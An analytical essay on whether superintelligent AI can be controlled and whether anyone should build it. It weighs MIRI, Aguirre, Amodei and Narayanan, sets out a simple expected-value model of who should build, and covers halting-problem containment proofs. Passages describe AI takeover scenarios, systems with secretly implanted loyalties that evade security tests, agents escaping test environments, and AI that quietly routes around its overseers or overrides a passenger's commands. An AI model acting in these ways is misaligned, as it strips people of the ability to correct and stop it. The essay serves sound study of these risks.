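# Whether advanced AI can be controlled, and whether development should wait until it can

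## The question, the terms and where the argument came from

Superintelligence means an AI system that would greatly exceed humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some argue that no human would win a race to build it, because no company or state could control the result. Others argue that a careful builder can make it go well, so it matters a great deal who builds it first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the first view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some of the companies that now build the most capable systems were started partly because of the second view. The two camps use the same terms, but people use the main ones loosely, and much of the disagreement is about what "control" means.

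### What the words mean

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A program that beats every living Go player but can do nothing else is therefore not a superintelligence. Go still gives an idea of the size of the gap. By MIRI's account, Go programs went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead over humans in research, software, persuasion and military planning all at once.

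Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of shortening its waiting list. An aligned system gets patients treated sooner, while a misaligned one might shorten the list by deleting names. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic, uses a chess comparison to explain why alignment gets harder as systems improve. A novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Hospital managers are in the novice's position if they understand scheduling far less well than the system does.

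Controllability is the separate question of whether people can reliably direct, correct and stop a system, including one that is more capable than they are. The hospital's system is controllable if the staff can switch it off, and if it obeys when they tell it halfway through to leave the cancer patients where they are. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, lists five requirements for "meaningful human control" in *Control Inversion* (2025): people must be able to comprehend the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Comprehension matters because staff who cannot follow what the system is doing will not know when to switch it off, even if the off switch works.

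Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside anyone's direction and people have no clear way to regain control. For example, a hospital would have lost control of its scheduling system if the system had copied itself onto machines outside the hospital and kept rewriting the schedule from there, with nobody able to find the copies. A single disobeyed instruction would not qualify if staff could still shut the system down.

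Definitions of loss of control vary. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines it in its *Q&A* on the subject (2026) as a model diverging so far from its authorized constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition in the Chinese literature on AI. They write that the general term can mean either that something has stopped working according to its rules or to human wishes, or that people have lost the ability to operate and manage it. The hospital's system could be out of control in the first sense while the staff could still switch it off.

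Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what control is. They define it in terms of people rather than AI, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI systems disrupt the food supply. People might also keep control of what they care about without directly commanding the AI. Control comes in degrees and is relative to who holds it and at what level.

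### Aligned but not controlled

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses one example to distinguish four kinds of control in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- **Explicit control.** The car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. It carries out the command nearly literally.
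- **Implicit control.** The car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- **Aligned control.** The car drives to the first rest stop, because its model of the passenger indicates that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom.
- **Delegated control.** The car waits for no command at all. It stops at the gym, because the passenger could benefit from a workout.

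With each case in the list, the AI relies less on what the passenger says and more on its own model of the passenger. In the last case the passenger has said nothing, and Yampolskiy describes the AI as being in control.

Yet the car that drives to the gym may be perfectly aligned. The passenger may be better off for the workout and may agree afterwards, but has no way to insist on going home instead.

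A formal definition of alignment by the researcher Gordon Worley, which Yampolskiy quotes, makes the gap easy to see. Let *H* be a person, *A* an AI system and *X* a set of options. *U_H* and *U_A* are functions that score each option for the person and for the machine. Then *A* is aligned with *H* over *X* if, for every pair of options *x* and *y* in *X*,

*U_H*(*x*) ≤ *U_H*(*y*) implies *U_A*(*x*) ≤ *U_A*(*y*).

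The formula holds when the machine ranks *y* at least as high as *x* whenever the person does. If the passenger, on reflection, prefers the gym to home, a car that ranks them the same way passes. The formula has no term for a command, a correction or an off switch, so a car can satisfy it while ignoring everything its passenger says.

The reverse also happens. The car under explicit control obeys, and it leaves its passenger stationary in fast traffic.

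Capability control limits what an AI system can do, through a restricted environment, a shut-off mechanism or a tripwire. Motivational control is the attempt to give the system goals that would keep it from doing harm even without those limits. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure for superintelligence, so long-term control would depend mainly on motivation. He thinks this leads to a dilemma, because people in charge may give contradictory or malevolent orders, while putting a machine in charge means that people are not. He also argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Losing control, he adds, would mean that the superintelligence decides everything, which is not necessarily an existential catastrophe.

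### The argument in premises

A builder, here, is the company or state that first develops a given level of AI. The builder-irrelevance argument runs as follows.

1. Somebody can build superintelligence.
2. No builder will be able to control it.
3. An uncontrolled superintelligence is about equally bad for everyone, its builder included.
4. So the builder's identity matters little, and nobody should build it yet.

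Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument bluntly in the online supplement to their book, where they answer no to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They write that present techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Fixing this would normally take a lot of trial and error, but they say AI development leaves no room for error. They compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who had a well-understood machine and neglected its safety manuals, because AI engineers have no such manuals. They also argue that good intentions do not help, because an AI does not absorb its preferences from the people closest to it.

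MIRI supports the first premise by arguing that AI is not limited to human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can often give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips, and a system that improves its own design could use each improvement to make the next. MIRI's staff would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

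The second premise has a weaker and a stronger version, and people often shift between them. MIRI holds the weaker one. It predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, so its claim could stop being true as the field advances. Yudkowsky has even said, in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, that with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances of solving it eventually. Yampolskiy himself makes the stronger claim that control is permanently impossible. The word "yet" in the conclusion fits the weaker version, because under the stronger one the wait would never end. A conditional prohibition, meaning a ban on developing superintelligence until stated conditions are met, also fits the weaker version. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter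 of October 2025, asks for such a ban.

The third premise has to show that if nobody controls advanced AI, nobody gains from it. If everyone dies, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the outcome is the same for everyone. Aguirre reaches the same conclusion without assuming extinction. He argues, as summarized in Import AI (2025), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that AI will increasingly absorb power rather than grant it as a tool does, so the winner of the race will end up with less power than it set out to get. Chin and colleagues distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to influence the world, and note that writers often imply the first leads to the second without describing concretely how.

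Those who favor building carefully mostly deny the second premise. They usually claim that builders can achieve partial safety through measures that make loss of control less likely or less severe without ruling it out. Yampolskiy rejects this claim where extinction is at stake, writing that "there is no such thing as partial safety."

Anthropic takes a more conditional position than the slogans on either side would suggest. It sets out three scenarios for how hard safety will turn out to be:

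- In the optimistic one, techniques that already exist are largely sufficient for alignment.
- In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, and a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic one, it is simply an empirical fact that people cannot control or dictate values to a system broadly more capable than themselves, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems."

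Anthropic accepts that premise 2, if true, is reason enough not to build advanced AI. It does not claim to know whether the premise is true. In 2023 it wrote that developers should act as if they may be in the pessimistic case until they have enough evidence that they are not.

### How the argument developed

People worried about controlling advanced AI before the field had a name for the problem. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas on the subject, includes this passage.

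I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, or "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. He was not much troubled by the possibility that the first two would appear in America and Russia, because they would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which might even lead to world government. His guess for the date was 1978.

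Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which people still cite, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote the passage usually drop this proviso. The proviso is strange because Good expected the machine itself to supply the method of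 controlling it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, discussed the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and objected that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

By 1998 Good had changed his mind. That year he wrote a short autobiography for an award, in the third person and apparently never published, which Barrat later found. In it Good wrote that he suspected the word "survival" in his famous opening should be "extinction". He thought that people were lemmings and that international competition would keep them from preventing a takeover by the machines, an argument also made in the present debate.

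The founders of the laboratories drew the opposite lesson from the same competition. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation of correspondence from the lawsuit between the two men, and is also quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. OpenAI came out of that exchange. Two of its other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later told Musk that its goal was to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most tasks). Musk feared that Demis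 Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create one, and Brockman and Sutskever shared the fear. A dictator needs an AI that takes orders, so anyone who worries about the wrong person commanding it has set premise 2 aside, at least for that stage of the technology.

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic argues that an organisation that puts safety first needs frontier models to study, because the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. This reasoning has less to do with beating a particular rival. The company acknowledges that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

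The case against building at all took its present form in 2025. In March Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, whose subtitle calls for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence". The book by Yudkowsky and Soares followed in September, and *Control Inversion* later in the autumn. These authors reject both Altman's 2015 starting point and his conclusion. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that stopping is possible and might not even be very hard, and that the main obstacle is that world leaders have not yet realised the danger.

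### Which evidence bears on which premise

Capability trends and forecasts are evidence about premise 1, which neither MIRI nor Anthropic disputes in substance. Most of the dispute is over premise 2. Mathematical proofs concern its strong form, that control is impossible for any builder at any time. Experiments on current models bear on the weaker form, because they measure how well particular safeguards work with today's methods. Their results are hard to interpret because, as Anthropic itself points out, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Incidents and the conduct of companies are evidence about practice, including whether builders use the controls they have and whether some builders are more careful than others. Expert opinion bears on both premises, and people rely on it most for claims that nobody can yet test.

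Evaluating premise 3 requires comparing what would happen if a builder kept temporary or partial control, both what the builder would gain or lose and what everyone else would then face from that builder. Getting from the three premises to "nobody should build it yet" requires models of racing and delay, because a person could accept all three and still doubt that any one country or company makes the world safer by stopping on its own.

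## When the builder's identity stops mattering, and when it still does

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with readers who would rather have responsible people build superintelligence first. They write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that "it doesn't matter whether the 'good guys' or the 'bad guys' build superintelligence," or how careful the builders say they are being. Both claims depend on their judgement that AI researchers are "flying blind and winging it, with almost no chance of success." If the chance of success is close to zero for everybody, a good builder has almost no advantage over a bad one. They would need a different argument if the chance were higher.

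### Why winning might bring no power

Aguirre's argument in *Control Inversion* relies less on the incompetence of today's engineers. He gives three reasons why people could not control a superintelligence. First, controlling it would pit them against something faster and more strategic than they are, and he thinks any restrictions they imposed at the start would fail. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think so much faster and more deeply than its supervisors that their control would be impossible or meaningless. Third, companies are racing to develop AI and face economic pressure to hand decisions over to it, which weakens the control measures they have.

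The claim about aligned systems is the least obvious of these. Aguirre illustrates it with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of business, or ten forty-hour weeks. Clark, describing the analogy in Import AI, says the company would develop well-meaning ways to route around a boss who is hardly ever available, until it had moved as much authority as possible to itself. This would happen without a rebellion, and the executive would keep the title and the office. Clark, whose own company is in the race, found this "quite persuasive".

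Part of the analogy's force comes from competition, though. An executive who knew about the difference in speed could require the company to wait for his signature before every large decision. The company would then lose business to rivals that did not wait. A law that made all of them wait would remove that problem, but the executive would still have to understand what he was signing.

Aguirre concludes that the first builder of superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all", so winning the race would determine only who released an uncontrollable power into the world.

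Aguirre calls control of superintelligence "essentially unattainable", but allows that it might be technically possible in theory if developers built formally verified systems with extreme care and made them more capable in small steps. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, whereas ordinary testing only samples its behaviour. *Provably safe systems* (2023) presents this approach as the only path to guaranteed control. Aguirre thinks it would require the industry to reverse its priorities and practices almost completely. His concession limits what his argument can support, because a builder that did reverse them might succeed where the others failed, and then it would matter a great deal which builder came first.

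### Three meanings of "cannot be controlled"

Premise 2, that no builder will be able to control superintelligence, could mean that control is impossible in principle, with present methods, or in the time a race allows. Each version supports a different policy.

If advanced AI is impossible to control in principle, as Yampolskiy argues, then it should never be built. A pause would only delay the loss of control.

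Yudkowsky and Soares argue that control is impossible with present methods, and Aguirre's concession puts him close to their position. On this view, development should be banned until someone discovers how to control advanced AI. Nobody can predict when that will happen, so the ban can't have a fixed length. Ten years might pass without a discovery, in which case the ban should stay.

The mildest version is that builders could learn to control advanced AI but won't manage it if they race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability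 could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong," if companies used the time to work on alignment. This view supports pacing development but doesn't require a ban.

Asking what a two-year delay would achieve is a good test of which version a person holds. On Yampolskiy's view, it would postpone the danger by two years, while on Amodei's it would greatly reduce the risk. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". That is true only if the extra research would leave the odds unchanged, and Miotti does not argue for this. Instead he describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control", which makes premise 2 true by definition. Amodei could accept the definition and reply that Anthropic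 is building something else. They would then be back to arguing about whether humans can control what Anthropic is building.

If a company's agents break out of a test environment this year, their escape is evidence about this year's methods. It is weak evidence about what ten more years of research could achieve, and almost none about what is possible in principle. People easily confuse the three versions because any failure of control seems to support all of them.

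### Who should build, and whether anyone should

A simple formula makes it easier to see when the builder's identity matters. Let *p_i* be the probability that builder *i* keeps control of the system, *G_i* the value to the world of a system that *i* controls, and *N* the value of not building. Count loss of control as 0. The expected value of *i* building is then

*V_i* = *p_i* × *G_i*.

Deciding who should build requires comparing different builders' *V*, but deciding whether anyone should build requires comparing the highest *V* with *N*.

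Suppose most people would trust builder A, but not builder B, with a superintelligence. Set *G_A* at 100, *G_B* at 40 and *N* at 50. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Chance of keeping control | Value if A builds | Value if B builds | Difference | Better than not building (50)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for both | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Neither |
| 0.9 for both | 90 | 36 | 54 | A only |
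| 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B | 20 | 4 | 16 | Neither |

If A and B each have a 0.01 chance of control, the world is roughly as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it. A building is still two and a half times as good as B building, but both are worth almost nothing. If the chance is 0.9 for each, the people who want the right side to win are correct. A should build, and it is worth some effort to keep B from building, since B building has a value of 36, which is worse than nobody building.

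When builder A's chance is 0.2 and builder B's is 0.1, A is worth five times as much as B. Anyone who had to choose between them should care which one they pick, but even so, neither should build.

Who should build advanced AI and whether anyone should build it are separate questions, but people on both sides confuse them. Some show that A would be a more careful and decent builder than B and conclude that A should go ahead, which doesn't follow if A is worth less than 50. Others conclude that because nobody should build, it makes no difference who does, which doesn't follow either. If A had a 49% chance of keeping control and B had none, A would be worth 49 and B nothing, so it would matter which of them built it, even though it would be better for both to stay out.

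Rearranging the formula shows that each builder needs a chance of control greater than *N* / *G_i*. This threshold is 0.5 for A and 1.25 for B. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, B should not build even with perfect control, so research on controllability can make building worthwhile for A but not for B.

The three versions of premise 2 are claims about how *p* changes over time. If control is impossible in principle, *p* stays at 0. If present methods are the obstacle, *p* stays low until someone discovers better ones. If the race is the obstacle, *p* rises with each year of work. Suppose ten years of research would raise A's chance from 0.2 to 0.7. Waiting would then be worth up to 70, minus any losses from the delay, and to justify building today, A would have to beat that figure instead of 50. This assumes that the whole world can choose not to build. If a rival will not stop, *N* must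 be lower, and estimating how much lower requires a model of the race.

Counting loss of control as 0 also needs a defence. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to question the common assumption that AGI would use its power against human welfare. Suppose that an uncontrolled system is worth *L*, so that

*V_i* = *p_i* × *G_i* + (1 − *p_i*) × *L*.

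With *L* at 30 and a chance of 0.01 for both builders, A is worth 30.7 and B 30.1, so the difference is still 0.6. The claim that identity hardly matters can therefore hold even if not everyone dies, as long as an uncontrolled system turns out the same whoever built it, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it would.

The claim that nobody should build also requires *L* to be lower than *N*. If *L* were 60, A would be worth 60.4 even with a 0.01 chance of control, and building would be better than not building. Premise 3 is that an uncontrolled superintelligence is "about equally bad for everyone". "Equally" supports the claim that the builder's identity doesn't matter, and "bad" supports the claim that nobody should build.

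### Amodei: the risk depends on how people build

Amodei (2026) disputes the idea that *p* is a fixed number that builders discover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he rejects the picture of AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" and argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Whether people lose control of a model depends, he says, on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, but that nobody can reduce it to zero.

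Amodei also has a theory of how one careful company improves the others, which he calls the Race to the Top. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If his method works, a careful builder raises *p* for its rivals as well as for itself. Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

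Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in December with *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He accepts that careless builders can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he finds that Amodei asserts, without argument, that the same will be true of superintelligence. He also thinks the standard Anthropic sets for others is "woefully inadequate", and that its rivals are getting a poor bargain because they copy its haste along with its good practices.

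Yudkowsky and Soares would answer instead that care helps only when builders have guidance to follow, and that AI companies lack the manuals that the operators at Chernobyl had. On this view, Amodei is right that choices change *p*, but only within a very small range. If a builder tripled its chance of control from 0.01 to 0.03, A would still be worth only 3 in the example.

Evidence from current models can't easily settle this, because both sides expect care to help at current levels of capability. They disagree about whether it will keep helping as systems become more capable. Amodei's essay sensibly describes what careful builders do, but it barely explains why their measures should still work on a system that understands those measures better than the builders do.

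Amodei accepts the conditional at the centre of the argument. He believes that people can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz asks why Amodei thinks he would find out. The question is a fair one for Anthropic in particular, because the company has itself warned that the worst scenarios might look like good ones until late. A company that stops only when it sees evidence of danger could build a dangerous system before seeing any. In 2023, Anthropic instead advised assuming the worst until there was enough evidence against it, which put the burden of proof on those who claim that AI is safe.

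Some evidence suggests that the company will hold back for less than that. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. But a delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a permanent stop, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would keep the larger promise.

Amodei's other objections to a pause have little to do with *p*. He thinks that stopping is infeasible, that it would sacrifice great benefits, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The last objection depends on the builder's identity mattering, which it does only if somebody can keep control of the AI for long enough to use it. Mowshowitz suggests testing how much Amodei's opposition depends on this objection by asking whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would,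 his objection is to rivals who keep going. Mowshowitz presumes that he would not, in which case Amodei must put *N* quite low even in a world with no rivals, and should defend that separately.

### When control works and the wrong people have it

Chin and colleagues hold that control is relative to whoever has it. If they are right, a company could keep perfect control of its AI while the country around it lost control of the company. The formula does not cover this case because it treats control as something a builder either keeps or loses.

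*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this might happen. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. Advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. A company's chief executive could also give its AI systems a secret loyalty and have them pass it on to the systems they help design, eventually including some that run military equipment. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable models for themselves, giving them better strategic planning, cyber attacks and propaganda than anyone who might oppose them.

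They imagine a Dr. Reeves who runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty into every later model. Security tests fail to find it because his project is far ahead of the testers. The army buys drones and tanks that run on these models. When the President moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) has a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system.

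If this is a serious danger, the builder's identity matters most when control works. The post that introduces the coup report suggests that one person taking over the world might be worse than an AI doing so. If so, *G_B* is negative. With *G_B* at −20, raising B's chance of control from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the value of B building from −2 to −18, so giving B better control techniques makes the world worse.

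Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, extends the worry to every builder. He argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, whether or not the system gets out of control. He adds that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, even *G_A* may be lower than *N*, in which case nobody should build, however good control techniques become.

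Those who make the builder-irrelevance argument can answer that they meant it only for superintelligence. Aguirre writes that AI will "less and less" bestow power as it becomes more capable and autonomous, which implies that it bestows some now. Miotti would ban only superintelligence and let other AI development continue, for defence among other things. On this view, the builder's identity matters until AI reaches some level of capability. Neither of them says what that level is, and the omission matters because the coup scenarios take place close to it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. At the extreme, they imagine millions of superintelligent systems helping one person seize power. Aguirre would call that last case impossible, because it assumes the kind of control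 that he says nobody will have.

The two dangers may also reinforce each other. The post suggests that coups would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One commenter argued that if this were so, and a coup also ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely, anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should welcome a coup. Another replied that a plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to check on it, because most people oppose the plan. That would give misaligned systems an excellent opportunity to take power themselves. The reply is plausible, and it implies that a builder who tries to use AI to seize power is also more likely to lose control of the AI.

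The authors suggest that the risk of coups could persuade people to slow AI development even if the risk of misalignment has not. It could also have the opposite effect. One reader observed that leaders who believe in the danger might install their own allies at the AI companies, or race faster so that their own side carries out any coup, without asking whether anyone should build advanced AI.

### From capability to power

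In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the argument at an earlier stage. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this requires neither technical breakthroughs nor drastic policy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

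The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, discusses a diagram from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that shows where they disagree with people like Yudkowsky. Those who worry about superintelligence assume that a more capable system is a more powerful one, so the only question left is how to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that capability turns into power by itself. An AI that can design a chemical plant cannot build one until people give it money, permits and contractors, and they can refuse. The two therefore look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation, and expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the large changes will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between capability and impact.

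If they are right, *p* is high for most competent builders. The first builder's identity would also matter less than the racing companies suppose, because a technology that takes decades to spread gives its inventor no decisive lead. MIRI reaches the same conclusion about identity for a very different reason.

One answer is that people will hand over the power themselves. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes how AI systems could become better thinkers than people, or merely cheaper or faster ones, and so come to make most decisions. People would then lose control of the future without any system having seized it. The page also lists an objection, that people already own software far better than they are at its task and do not seem disempowered by it. That is true of route planners and chess programs, but those programs are not asked to manage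 companies. Aguirre's point about economic pressure to delegate applies here, because the people who could refuse the AI its budget and permits will be competing with people who do not refuse.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that when a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it usually reshapes it to suit itself, in ways the earlier inhabitants cannot undo. But human conquerors arrived with weapons and aims of their own, so the history does not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's question of how an AI system would get either unless people supplied them.

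The disagreement may depend on whether AI starts to improve itself quickly. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement", the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion". MIRI expects such a discontinuity. Two months after the keynote, Amodei cited AI's growing role in building its own successors as one of his reasons for slowing down, The Indian Express reported. He has better information about this than most people, but also a commercial interest in promoting his company. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but maintains that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about jobs, but that doesn't settle whether people could still control the system in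 the laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if AI turns out to be normal, drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence will make things much worse. But a person can reject their premise and still oppose waiting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that control does require technical breakthroughs, and that this is why the United States must not slow down, since its adversaries would keep improving their offensive capabilities while its own defences stood still.

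## What mathematical proofs show about controlling AI

Several researchers claim to have proved that nobody can control advanced AI even in principle, or something close to it. If they are right, no technical breakthrough will help. Most of their proofs start from a result about computer programs that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. The result applies to AI systems, because they are programs too, but it implies much less about any particular system than the titles of some of the papers suggest.

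### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that adds two numbers finishes and stops, while one that prints the whole numbers in order runs forever because there is no last number. The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input.

Running a program and watching it doesn't always show whether it will ever stop. If it stops, the question is settled, but a program that is still running after a year might still stop later.

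Turing proved that no such method exists, and Alonzo Church proved it independently. Suppose a programmer has written a checker, Halt, that is always right. She can then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If Halt returns "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if Halt returns "runs forever", Contrary stops.

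Now she gives Contrary its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if Halt returns "stops", and stops if Halt returns "runs forever". Halt is wrong in both cases, so no checker can always be right.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly in a finite time. People can still answer many instances, such as whether a program that only adds two numbers will stop.

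In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether a login program accepts exactly one password. His theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. Safety depends on what a system does, so the theorem applies to it.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used the halting problem to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. Their paper, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They treat a superintelligence as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world in response. Containing it requires two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm people, and Control(*R*, *D*) lets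 *R* run if and only if doing so would not harm people.

They then show that anyone who had Harm could solve the halting problem.

1. Assume that Harm exists and is always right.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Nobody needs to know whether *T* halts on *I*.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that certainly harms people and takes a finite time.
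4. *T* runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone itself. If *T* halts, HaltHarm goes on to its second line and harms people. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there and harms nobody.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the result is "harmful", *T* halts, and if it is "harmless", *T* runs forever.
6. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

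Suppose *T* searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stops if it finds one. HaltHarm then hurts somebody only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who had Harm could settle the conjecture by using it to check whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

So far the proof is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to simulate any other program on any input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. They also set a strict standard for containment, which requires the control strategy to stop the system when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Keeping a superintelligence in a bunker with the power off would prevent harm but fail this standard, because it would also block everything useful.

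"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" says that since nobody can solve the problem exactly, the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is a much milder conclusion than the title suggests. A check that failed once in a trillion times would be enough to contain the system for most purposes. The paper offers no way to get the error that low for a superintelligence, but it doesn't prove that nobody can.

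The busy beaver puzzle shows how hard it can be to tell whether even a tiny program will ever stop. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols of any machine of its size that eventually stops. Before 2024, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. That year an online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the proof for every five-state machine, even though no single method can settle every size.

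### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy had already noted, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that the containment proof holds "only for arbitrary programs". His own argument is broader, and he wants to prove mathematically, from stated axioms, that control is impossible. Yudkowsky once distinguished this sense of "impossible" from "I can't see any way to do that," and said that he had always meant the latter. Yampolskiy addresses the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that easier versions have solutions. For example, people can check a tic-tac-toe program line by line and control it completely.

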